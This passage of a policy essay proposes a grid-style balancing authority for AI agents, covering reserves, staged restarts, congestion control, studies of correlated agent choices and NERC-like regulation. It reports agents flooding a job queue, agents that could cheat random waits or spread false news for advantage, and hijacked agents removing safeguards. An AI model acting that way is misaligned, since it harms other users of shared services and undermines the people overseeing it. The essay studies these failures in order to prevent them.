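This rule is practical for grids because their largest single loss is a small share of the total. Even PJM's record withdrawal in July 2026 was less than 4% of its load, compared with 60% in the example. If ten models did 10 units each and could all do 20% more, the other nine could add 18 units when one failed, more than covering the loss of 10. They would need no extra reserve as long as only one failed at a time.

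Offering customers discounts to wait makes the three-model case cheaper. Suppose 30% of each model's work can stop on request, in return for a discount of $200,000 a month per unit. That leaves 70 units of essential work. B and C can do 48 at full capacity, so the reserve has to cover only 22. The reserve costs $22 million a month and the discounts cost $6 million, for a total of $28 million instead of $52 million.

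No provider has much reason to pay even that by itself. If B's owner built the reserve, the reserve would earn nothing until A failed. If A failed for one day a year, B's owner would have to charge 365 times the normal price that day to recover its costs. A's owner could build the reserve, but a software fault or government order that stopped A might stop the reserve too, and A's owner would hardly want to finance B's expansion instead. A's customers could pay B to keep capacity ready, but each may hope to use capacity that others have paid for.

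The providers could agree to share the cost, though competitors who coordinate their capacity may break competition law. *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), by Australia's two main financial regulators, APRA and ASIC, tells firms to seek an exemption before coordinating in ways that raise this risk.

On the British grid, NESO buys the response for everybody and recovers the money through charges on electricity suppliers. American grid operators are considering "bring-your-own-capacity" rules for very large consumers, which they included in their November 2026 filings, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). A similar rule for agents could make A's owner arrange backup with somebody else, so the company whose size creates the need would pay for it.

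### Have firms tested their fallbacks?

As far as supervisors can tell, most firms are not ready to replace agents that are slowed or stopped. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees. APRA (2026) found that some relied heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and that few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would replace a critical provider. The regulator now expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations. The firms examined were among the country's largest and most closely supervised financial firms, so smaller companies elsewhere are probably no better prepared.

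Business surveys also suggest that switching is hard, although the companies behind them sell related services. In IBM's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, 71% of 1,000 executives said it would be difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model, and only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of what their AI depended on. They reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years, and 81% said a seven-day vendor outage would cause severe or critical disruption. In Bain's *Resilience by Design*, 58% of firms that had tried to migrate said the attempt failed or took far more effort than expected. A planned migration is usually a bigger job than a temporary switch, but it also allows months of preparation.

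Ticong describes a simple test in which a firm removes the main model from a workflow for a while and sees whether employees can finish the same task without requesting new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer. But a test by one firm leaves out the other firms that would be switching at the same time. Many firms would have to run the test together to find out whether B can take A's customers.

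### Taking over another institution's basic functions

Breeden asked in her June speech whether one financial institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. She was thinking of cyberattacks. Her example was Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" program, in which banks kept a common network of branches open through wartime power cuts. She also asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from bare machines.

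Agents are easiest to replace when their basic function is small and standard. Another bank could make essential payments for a customer if it had the balance and proof of identity. A hospital's scheduling agent is harder to replace, because the substitute would need access to staff records, knowledge of local rules and permission to change the rota. Hospitals would have to arrange all of this beforehand, and every standing permission gives an attacker another way in. It may be more realistic for hospitals to share a minimum, such as a current copy of the rota that a neighboring hospital's staff can read and edit, than to share an agent.

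### Coming back in stages

Agents that return all at once can cause a second emergency. In the three-model example, suppose A is out for two hours and customers save the unfinished work, leaving a backlog of 52 × 2 = 104 units. If the customers' software resubmits everything in the first ten minutes, A receives those 104 units on top of the 10 it would normally get in that time, or more than 11 times its usual load. AWS ran into the same problem during its recovery in October 2025.

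NERC advises transmission operators to include limits on reconnection speed in their agreements with large consumers. PJM (2026) proposed rules in November that would require computing loads of 50 MW or more to stay connected through routine faults, and plans to develop limits on how quickly these loads can raise or lower their consumption.

A model provider could stage a restart with its existing rate limits. If A can also handle 20% more work than normal, the three models together can do 120 units an hour, compared with the normal 100, so clearing the backlog of 104 units takes at least 104 / 20 = 5.2 hours. A's owner might readmit hospitals first and then a tenth of its other customers every half hour, pausing whenever errors rise. Each group would also need a random delay, like the one for car chargers.

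The agents would also need an instruction to check, before they resume, what they had already done and whether anyone still wants the rest. This would remove outdated tasks from the backlog, such as booking seats on trains that have already left.

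## Is a central authority needed at all?

Each customer's software can add a random delay before restarting without a central authority. Perhaps the whole problem can be handled the same way. If every agent spread out its requests, waited after a refusal and slowed down when a service was busy, nobody would need the power to stop other people's agents. The internet has worked roughly this way since the late 1980s.

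### The collapse of October 1986

Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* reports that in October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At the lower rate, a page of 3,000 characters would have taken ten minutes to send instead of three-quarters of a second.

Computers send data in packets, and the receiver acknowledges them. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. When networks were busy, acknowledgements came late, so senders repeated packets that had only been delayed. The copies lengthened the queues, which delayed more acknowledgements. In a revised version of their paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) describe gateways, the machines that join networks, dropping 10% of incoming packets because their buffers overflowed.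 They blamed the obvious ways of implementing the protocols more than the protocols themselves.

The remedy was to change how senders behave. Each sender limits how many unacknowledged packets it may have in transit. It raises the limit by a fixed amount while acknowledgements keep arriving, and halves it when a packet goes missing. Engineers call this additive increase and multiplicative decrease (AIMD).

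Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 units, and one of them starts with most of it:

| Step | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link is full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Both add 25, and the link is full again | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Both add 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |

Equal increases don't change the gap between the two senders, and each halving cuts it in half. After six halvings the gap is below one unit, even though neither sender has any information about the other. Some capacity sits idle, because traffic in this example swings between 50 and 100 units and averages 75.

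This worked partly because a full link drops packets no matter who sent them, so every sender got the signal. Later versions also treat growing delay as an early sign of congestion, as Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* explains. Many machines also ran the Berkeley Unix networking code that Jacobson and Karels had found to be at fault, so correcting that one program changed many senders.

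Cheating probably brought little benefit at first. The internet had only about 10,000 users in 1986, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, and a slower file transfer seldom mattered much. But a program could cheat by opening extra connections. If one program opens ten connections and another opens one, AIMD gives the first about ten-elevenths of the link they share.

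### What carries over to agents

An overloaded web server can already signal that it needs fewer requests by returning the code 429, which means "too many requests", and stating how long to wait. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a synthetic-data generation tool that follows these replies and adjusts its own request limit by AIMD. But agents that reserve three refundable hotel rooms each get no comparable warning, because every booking succeeds until the city is full.

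Agents already share some software. A few model providers and makers of agent programs could add a rule to most agents with one update, though anyone who runs an open-weight model could remove it.

The incentive to cheat is much stronger than it was in 1986. If 10,000 passengers' agents wait random times before trying for 400 seats, each has a 4% chance of getting one. An agent that skips the wait is almost certain to get a seat. The railway can remove that advantage by assigning places in its queue at random, but then the restraint comes from the railway, not the agents.

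Agents do not reliably restrain themselves without a rule requiring it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

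### Backing off

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) applied AIMD to coding agents in *HiveMind*. They had started 11 agents on one Anthropic account, and three crashed when their connections failed. They estimate that all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart.

Their program sits between the agents and the model provider and limits the number of open requests, *c*. By default it adjusts the limit as follows, between a fixed minimum and maximum:

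- If the average reply arrives within a target time, *c* becomes *c* + 0.5.
- If replies are slower than that, or a request fails, *c* becomes 0.5 × *c*.

On a simulated server with 10 to 50 agents, between 73% and 100% of the agents failed without the program, and between 0% and 18% failed with it. AIMD accounted for only a little of this improvement. When Agyemang and colleagues switched off one feature at a time in a test with 11 agents, one more agent failed without AIMD, while seven more failed without automatic retries.

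HiveMind is also a small central coordinator, because one program spaces out all the requests on an account. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents collide when they retry separately. Pandey and Singh stopped their software from crashing by using random and growing waits, but they also recommend adding a circuit breaker that covers all the agents.

Participants do not all have to cut back at once. *Smart nudging for efficient routing through networks* (2025) uses a version of AIMD in which each participant responds to the congestion signal with probability Γ / (*R* × *g*′(*R*)). Here *R* is the participant's average share so far, *g*′(*R*) is the extra benefit it would get from a slightly larger share, and Γ is a scaling constant. Over time, the average shares converge on the division with the greatest total benefit. But a participant that exaggerates its benefit cuts back less often and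 ends up with too much.

An agent can also use less capacity without stopping. *BeLLMan* (2025) describes a controller that signals a model service's own applications to shorten their answers when the service is busy. In preliminary tests, this kept response times under control without noticeably affecting quality.

### Random choices should come from code

Language models are poor at acting randomly, which is a problem for random delays, the measure that looks easiest to copy from car chargers. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents, unable to communicate, were given a task that a third of the group should take part in. The group's loss was (*f* − 1/3)², where *f* is the fraction that took part. Four agents that each took part independently with probability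 1/3 would lose (1/3 × 2/3) / 4 = 0.056 on average.

Groups running on GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to that figure when each agent had its own random identification number. When all four agents saw the same number, about nine groups in ten acted unanimously and the loss rose to about 0.2. The models appeared to use the number as a random draw, mostly taking part when it fell in the lowest third of its range. When the agents were explicitly told to choose randomly and independently, 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups still acted unanimously.

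Many systems issue identifiers that begin with the time of creation. In another of these tests, agents whose identifiers came from the same millisecond took part at least 93% of the time instead of 33%, because their numbers all began with the same low digits. Identifiers created minutes apart also share their leading digits, so thousands of agents that stranded passengers start after the same flight cancellation could make the same "random" choice.

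When the researchers instead gave each agent a private random number, the agent took part if and only if its number was below 1/3, in all 768 answers. So ordinary code should draw the random delay, and the model should only have to follow it.

Private numbers can also spread agents across services. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, nine agents chose between server A, which could complete six jobs, and server B, which could complete two. All nine learned that A was working again after a failure. On four of the five models tested, nearly every agent then chose A, so only about six jobs finished. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished.

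Adding a different random number to each agent's instructions, without saying what it was for, raised the average number of jobs completed from 6.00 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A until the researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A, after which it completed 7.46 jobs on average. The threshold is close to 2/9, the fraction of the jobs that B could take. Writing such a rule therefore requires both the capacity and the number of agents, and a single passenger's agent has neither piece of information.

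### Warnings that start a stampede

In *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, an MIT Media Lab article, Chopra (2025) calls these rushes "digital stampedes" and gives the example of two million agents all trying to buy Taylor Swift tickets at 10 am. He proposes that agents pass weak signals through friends of friends, such as news that several groups are moving from Friday to Tuesday, without sharing personal data.

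*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system based on this idea. Each agent tells its neighbors what it has decided and how that decision would change if conditions changed. For example, an agent might report that it would order 15 more units if demand rose by 10%. The agents combine these statements into shared settings, such as a target stock level, which guide their next decisions.

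The researchers tested the protocol on a supply chain of four firms, in which customer demand doubled in the fourth round. Agents that shared only their decisions and reasons had costs of $7,300. With the protocol, costs were $4,251, or 41.8% lower, and orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. In a simulation of 12 fishing companies, the protocol kept the fishery above a critical level for two seasons longer but did not save it.

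These results come from Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model, with three to five trials of each setup. The protocol also assumes that agents are honest. In the ticket example, an agent could get a better seat by spreading false news that Friday was crowded.

Even an honest warning can make AI agents crowd together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 50 agents on GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. If *n* of them chose a road, the trip took 20 + 80*n*/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many other drivers would see the tip and switch. About 96% of the agents chose the road the tip hadn't named, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes.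 With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the busy road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but few did.

The result depends on the model. The same warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Groups of 20 people who received the tip and the warning averaged 62 minutes, probably because some people habitually follow such tips and others avoid them.

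The warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20 GPT agents, the average travel time was 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 65 when five were warned and 95 when all 20 were. Agents who weren't warned saw only the previous day's travel times. But somebody has to choose which five to warn, and that is already a modest form of central coordination.

The format of a message can also affect whether agents synchronize. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, found that numerical summaries of the other agents' positions synchronized groups of GPT agents, while histograms did not. Claude showed the reverse at the stronger of two settings. A warning sent to all agents in a standard format might therefore spread out one company's agents but bunch another's together.

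### Prices that rise with load

A price can give agents a reason to wait without giving them any information about each other. Suppose a booking site handles 600 requests a minute, or one every tenth of a second, and 2,000 agents are waiting. A new request that goes to the front delays each of them by a tenth of a second, or 200 seconds in total. Under a congestion price, the newcomer pays for those 200 seconds of delay.

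*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes model providers' batch discounts and reserved capacity as approximations of such a price. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) gives the theory for choosing among models. Each job goes independently to the model with the lowest total of ordinary cost and congestion price. The overall result is best only if these choices produce the loads used to set the prices. If prices lag behind demand, every agent may choose the same model because of an outdated low price.

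Prices also favor people who can pay more. A passenger who needs to reach a hospital tonight could lose the last seat to a wealthier passenger with a dinner reservation.

### Would a mix of models help?

The evidence is mixed on whether using different models fixes correlated behavior. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete repeatedly for a resource with between one and six places, using very small models of 124 to 410 million parameters. Mixed populations overloaded the resource more often than populations of the simplest identical agents when places were scarce, but less often when there were places for well over half of the agents.

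The comparison is weaker evidence about using a single model than it seems. Those identical agents each flipped a coin weighted by the number of places divided by the number of agents. They did well under scarcity because their choices were independent and matched to capacity. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with three or four agents on commercial models. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, though other conditions differed between the runs. Agents deciding by weighted coin flips would have overloaded it in 26% to 31% of rounds.

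Different models may also make the same choice. In the study of random choices, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier at least 91% of the time, whereas independent choices would have agreed about 53% of the time. Mixing models can also make coordination harder. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites research by Hayler and colleagues in which agents coordinated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. Even copies have trouble coordinating in larger groups. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 models without communication and found that performance fell substantially in games with four or more agents.

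### One coordinator or many agents

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared central and separate control. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs than their shared computing budget allowed. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

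Good local rules helped separate agents outperform a coordinator in another setting, a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients. Separate Opus 5 agents initially succeeded in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator. After the researchers gave the separate agents three instructions, including one to finish the booking before ending the call, they succeeded in 95.3%.

The coordinators served at most a few dozen people and read everyone's requests. Reading every request from a whole country's agents would be neither practical nor welcome. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) warns that a central coordinator can become a bottleneck, and finds that no single mix of central and local decisions worked best for every kind of task.

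### Objections to a control room

If a central authority failed, everything that relied on it would fail too. It could also make a mistake that affected every agent at once, which is the kind of correlated failure it was supposed to prevent. Local limits would therefore have to keep working without it, as relays on a power grid do.

A government could use the authority against companies or people it disliked. Outsiders could not tell whether that had happened with the order against Fable 5. Narrow powers reduce the danger, because an authority that can only cap requests to an overloaded service cannot shut down a company. But a cap on requests to a news site the night before an election could still help the party in power. Publishing the trigger for a cap, such as a measured response time, would make that abuse easier to spot. It would also let agents anticipate the cap and rush in first,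 as some traders do before a market halt.

The authority could detect a rush from request counts alone, but even these can reveal confidential information. If 40 agents from one company visit a bankruptcy lawyer's website, a competitor who saw the count might infer that the company is in financial trouble. Providers could instead report totals for each service without naming customers, which would be enough to detect a rush but not to investigate a crime.

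Central control might also slow innovation, especially if companies needed approval for each new kind of agent. A power to impose temporary caps would interfere much less, since most services would rarely need to be capped. Small companies would still have to pay for reporting data and responding to orders at night. Exempting small model providers would be reasonable, but exempting small deployers from everything would also exempt the stranded passengers, since each of them runs only one agent.

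A review afterwards can expose an unjustified order and lead to better rules, but it can't undo harm such as a missed train. Unless courts or regulators can award compensation, officials might treat the review as a formality.

### Where local rules are enough

Local rules work best when the strained service can signal to everyone, waiting costs little, and each agent that withdraws relieves the strain:

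| Event | Are local rules enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests to a website or model | Usually | The service can refuse requests, and most agents can wait |
| Agents returning after an outage | Usually | Random delays and gradually rising limits spread the load |
| A rush for a few train seats | Partly | The seller can keep its site running, but waiting costs an agent its seat |
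| Refundable bookings across a city | No | No hotel sees the total, and one that acts alone loses business |
| A market sell-off | No | Buyers who withdraw make the fall worse |
| A bank run | No | A customer who waits may lose money |
| An attack by hijacked agents | No | The attacker can remove the rules |

Some of the failures do not require a body that can stop agents. Deposit insurance gives bank customers less reason to join a bank run, whether or not they use agents, and hotels could agree on a standard deposit. A market sell-off or a spreading attack is harder to handle because somebody has to act within minutes across companies that have no reason to trust each other.

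## How could a balancing authority for agents be put together?

Electricity companies also had to learn to act together within minutes, even though none had authority over the others. In North America, this took 42 years and two enormous blackouts.

### From voluntary rules to fines

In November 1965, a blackout left 30 million people in eight northeastern states and Ontario without power for up to 13 hours, according to POWER's *Mandatory reliability rules are coming are you ready to comply*. Utilities had connected their networks so that they could help each other, but the connections also let a failure spread. The utilities founded NERC in June 1968. Members agreed to follow common procedures. NERC audited their preparations and assessed whether the system would have enough capacity, but it could not punish anyone.

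Many people saw the weakness long before Congress dealt with it. Western utilities began a compliance program in 1997, the year after a large blackout in their region, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*. By 1998, draft bills in Congress already proposed mandatory rules (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*).

On 14 August 2003, heavily loaded power lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed. The operators' alarms had also failed, and nobody grasped how serious the situation was until too late, according to Colorado Country Life's *Challenges Remain 50 Years After the Great Northeast Blackout*. The local utility had been without alarms for nearly two hours when the blackout spread, and the regional coordinator above it had incomplete data. More than 50 million people lost power.

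ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* reported at the time that NERC's president said either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. A joint US-Canadian task force found that several organizations had broken the rules, and it recommended mandatory standards with penalties.

NERC first rewrote its policies as 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005 but were still voluntary. That August, Congress made compliance compulsory. FERC put NERC in charge of the new regime in 2006 and approved 83 mandatory standards in 2007.

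Anyone designing a similar body for agents can learn from this sequence. The utilities developed common procedures through voluntary cooperation, but they had no reason to follow the inconvenient ones until the law required it. NERC also had to make its rules measurable before anyone could fairly fine a company for breaking them. Congress acted within two years of the 2003 blackout partly because it had been discussing the idea since the 1990s.

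The utilities already ran control rooms in 1965, but for agents somebody would have to build the control room as well as the rules.

### Governing the system instead of the agent

Most AI rules deal with one model or one company at a time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, argue that some failures arise only between agents, so the target has to be the whole system of interacting agents. They wrote their framework at Gradient Institute, a research organization, for the Australian government. It distinguishes three situations:

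- One organization controls every agent and can stop them all.
- Several organizations use a marketplace or similar scheme with agreed rules. Its operator can combine members' data to spot patterns that no member could see alone, and slow or pause everyone's agents.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where no common authority exists. An organization can protect its own agents and adopt voluntary standards, but it cannot make others do so.

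In one of their examples, shopping agents all switch to an insurer after a small price cut. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest company, which then raises its price too. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting purchase would dampen the cycle. A marketplace could impose that delay, but nobody could impose it on every insurer's website.

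Reid and colleagues want to keep the triggers for automatic pauses on shared resources secret to prevent gaming, although secrecy makes abuse harder to spot. The operator could perhaps address both problems by disclosing its triggers to a supervisor in confidence and publishing them after each use.

### Markets with fees and bonds

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) start from a more distant worry. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge from a network of specialized agents instead of a single model. Tests of each agent could miss it.

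One proposal is for agents to trade inside controlled markets, with gates between those markets and the outside world. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner. If activity rose too fast, automatic circuit breakers would raise fees or limit requests, and in the worst case pause all non-essential work until someone had analyzed the problem. Certified human overseers could also intervene.

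Under the proposal, agents would pay a small charge on each interaction for the burden they place on others. At a tenth of a cent per request, the agents that flooded the job queue in Anthropic's experiment would have been charged $2,400. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would also have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

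The main difficulty is the gates between the market and the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is valuable only if its agents can affect the world outside, and that every opening can also let problems spread beyond it. Purchasing and booking agents already work on the open web, and their owners would need a strong reason to move them into a gated market. The design may work better for a new marketplace than for agents already in use.

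### An AI version of NERC

CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* argues for copying NERC directly. Developers would write and enforce standards under a government agency's supervision. Its author, Christopher Covino, thinks the companies might accept this as the lesser of two evils, but warns that the grid's system took decades to develop.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) names NERC among its models for an industry-funded regulator of the most advanced AI. The regulator would check companies' safety practices before they released a model, and receive yearly reports from independent auditors. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, fills in more of the details. FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. In Thomas's version:

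- Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, until the supervisor adopted a better test.
- Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three.
- The supervising agency could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but cannot write one itself.
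- Compute hosts would pay for the body through a charge on computing, which they would pass on to customers.

Thomas prefers this structure to an ordinary agency because it can pay engineers about $1 million a year and write rules quickly. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, is more cautious, arguing from finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The example of NERC offers limited reassurance because, according to Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, policymakers and scholars have paid it little attention.

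Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the White House was considering the plan for an independent regulator. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on outside evaluators, a one-page text that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including independent oversight by company boards. The AI companies are roughly where the electric utilities were in 1968, except that the utilities had agreed on operating procedures and the AI companies have not.

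The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Its members could in principle also exchange warnings about agents, but the order does not call for this.

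| Arrangement | Who sees | Who decides | Who acts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid | Balancing authorities and reliability coordinators | The same bodies, under NERC's rules | Power stations and network companies | Electricity customers |
| Shared scheme in Reid and colleagues | The scheme's operator, using members' data | The operator, under an agreed contract | The operator and members | Presumably the members |
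| Agent market in Tomašev and colleagues | Automatic monitors and human overseers | Preset thresholds, then overseers | The market's own systems | Agents' owners, through fees, bonds and insurance |
| Industry body in Thomas | Examiners who audit developers | The board, with appeals to an agency and the courts | Developers, with the agency able to suspend a model | Compute hosts and their customers |
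| White House clearinghouse | Agencies and companies that volunteer | The participants jointly | Whoever maintains the faulty software | Mainly the federal budget and the participants |

The two American designs for an industry body focus on whether a model is fit for release, and neither includes a control room. In this they resemble NERC, which does not run the grid. But NERC supervises balancing authorities, and an AI version of it would have none to supervise.

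### Thirty thousand cancelled orders

A hypothetical emergency shows how the existing parts would work together. In this example, 4,000 firms use purchasing agents that run on one provider's model. The agents manage an average of 25 open orders per firm, or 100,000 in all, and the average order is worth $8,000. On a normal working day they cancel 1% of the orders, or about two a minute.

At 9 am the provider updates the model. The old version waited when a delivery date in a supplier's record was marked "to be confirmed", but the new version treats the delivery as failed, cancels the order and gives a polite reason. Reid and colleagues describe the same kind of misunderstanding over words such as "deadline", which two companies can interpret differently even if they use the same form.

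By 10 am the agents have cancelled 30,000 orders worth $240 million, at a rate of 500 a minute. The suppliers' agents, which run on other models, respond to the lost sales by cancelling orders worth half as much with their own suppliers, and so on up the chain. If this continued, total cancellations would approach 240 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = $480 million.

#### Detection

Each firm sees seven or eight cancellations, all with plausible explanations. If there are 2,000 suppliers, each loses about 15 orders in an hour, when it would normally lose one every other day. A supplier would notice, but might conclude that its customers had heard something bad about it.

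The provider can best see the jump from two cancellations a minute to 500. However, one firm's agent cancels through a purchasing system, another sends an email and a third edits a spreadsheet, so the provider would need software that recognizes all of these as cancellations. The monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic have described is mainly for detecting misconduct, and these agents are trying to be helpful. The process could fail at this step because nobody is required to count cancellations.

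A staged release would make detection much easier. If the provider first updated 200 of the firms, their agents would cancel about 25 orders a minute, against a normal rate of one every ten minutes. The other 3,800 firms would carry on as usual. Even if the provider took the full hour to react, the firms would lose $12 million of orders instead of $240 million.

#### Attribution

Say the provider's staff have noticed by 9:40. The cause could be the update, an attack or news of a tariff. The staff can give both versions of the model the same 50 orders and compare the results within minutes. A safety institute with access to both versions could run the same test, but it has no staff on call to do so.

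Nobody else could easily find the cause. A supplier's records list the cancellations but not the model behind them, and a firm's records do not show that 3,999 other firms have the same problem. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies sign their own sections of a shared log, so that investigators can combine the records. A signature would show that a company vouched for its record, but the record could still be false.

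If the agents ran on several providers' models and were all responding to the same news, no single provider could establish the cause by testing its own model. Somebody would have to combine the providers' figures, and no existing body has that job.

#### Decision

The provider can restore the old version on its own authority. But suppose the update also closed a security hole that let attackers hijack agents. Restoring the old version would save the orders but expose every hospital and bank that uses the model to attack. The provider would be making that choice for all of them while also considering its own risk of being sued.

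Public officials are poorly placed to take over the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act might cover this event, though not the overloaded railway, because here one model did something its developer had not intended and the damage may exceed $100 million. But the bill is not law, and nobody could calculate the damage by 10 am.

An authority with narrower powers could leave the update in place and require a temporary hold on cancellations. No American or European body appears to have that power over ordinary business orders.

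#### Action

The provider can block cancellations once it has software that recognizes them. Restoring an old version of the model may take longer, as OpenAI's day-long rollback in 2025 suggests. Firms that notice the problem can also stop their own agents. None of these measures stops the suppliers' agents, which run on other models and are still cutting orders because of sales that should not have been lost.

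A purchasing marketplace could do better with a rule that Reid and colleagues suggest for transactions in general, a waiting period before they become final. If cancellations took effect after two hours, all of them could be reversed until at least 11 am, and the suppliers' agents would not yet have reacted. The marketplace would not need to know that agents were involved. However, a firm with a good reason to cancel would also have to wait, and orders sent by email or through a direct connection would not be protected.

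#### Recovery

Withdrawing a bad update does not undo its effects. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for days.

Here, the firms would ask suppliers to reinstate 30,000 orders. If suppliers had already resold the goods from a fifth of those orders, the firms would need a new source for 6,000 orders, and their agents might all turn to the same few sellers. The provider could let the agents search in stages, but only the sellers would know how much stock they had left.

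It is also unclear who would pay. Covino expected CrowdStrike to escape legal responsibility while its customer Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, but a Georgia judge later let much of Delta's suit against CrowdStrike proceed. Bonds and insurance would help with isolated mistakes. But insurance, like a grid's reserves, depends on most failures being independent, and an insurer that covered all 4,000 firms would receive all their claims on the same morning.

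### Building it in the grid's order

The missing parts are fairly small compared with what already exists. Each large provider could act as the balancing authority for agents on its own models. A small coordinator above the providers would combine their figures, much as a reliability coordinator watches a whole region. Platforms would report how close they were to their limits and would have to handle agents on open-weight models.

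The first step could be to share data. Every minute, providers and large platforms would send the coordinator counts of the purchases, cancellations, transfers and bookings their systems were handling, sorted by industry or destination and without customers' names. The 30,000 cancellations would stand out in these counts even if they were spread across five providers.

Exchanging this information could raise the same competition-law problem as sharing reserves. Thomas suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement, exempt from antitrust liability, under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defense. His proposal is for safety testing, but the same approach might cover live counts.

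Measurable rules would follow, which might require a provider to release updates in stages and show in a drill that it could cap one kind of action within five minutes. Membership would have to be wider than Google and Thomas propose, because their bodies consist of companies that develop advanced models. NERC's standards bind both power stations and network companies, and a body for agents would similarly need to include marketplaces, payment networks and large deployers.

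Only a law could supply the last part, the power to order a cap or a hold and to fine anyone who ignored it. The law would also have to keep the coordinator separate from the body that wrote its rules, and give a public agency authority over both.

Cost need not be an obstacle. Staffing ten desks around the clock would take about 60 people. Even at $1 million a year each, which is what Thomas budgets for AI engineers, they would cost $60 million a year, or 0.02% of computing sales of $300 billion. The harder problem is that the companies have to start sharing data before a disaster prompts them to, which the utilities did not do.

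### Agents across borders

An American coordinator could address only part of the problem. If the faulty purchasing model came from a Chinese company, an American order might stop firms in the United States from using it, but agents running it in Germany or Brazil would go on cancelling orders.

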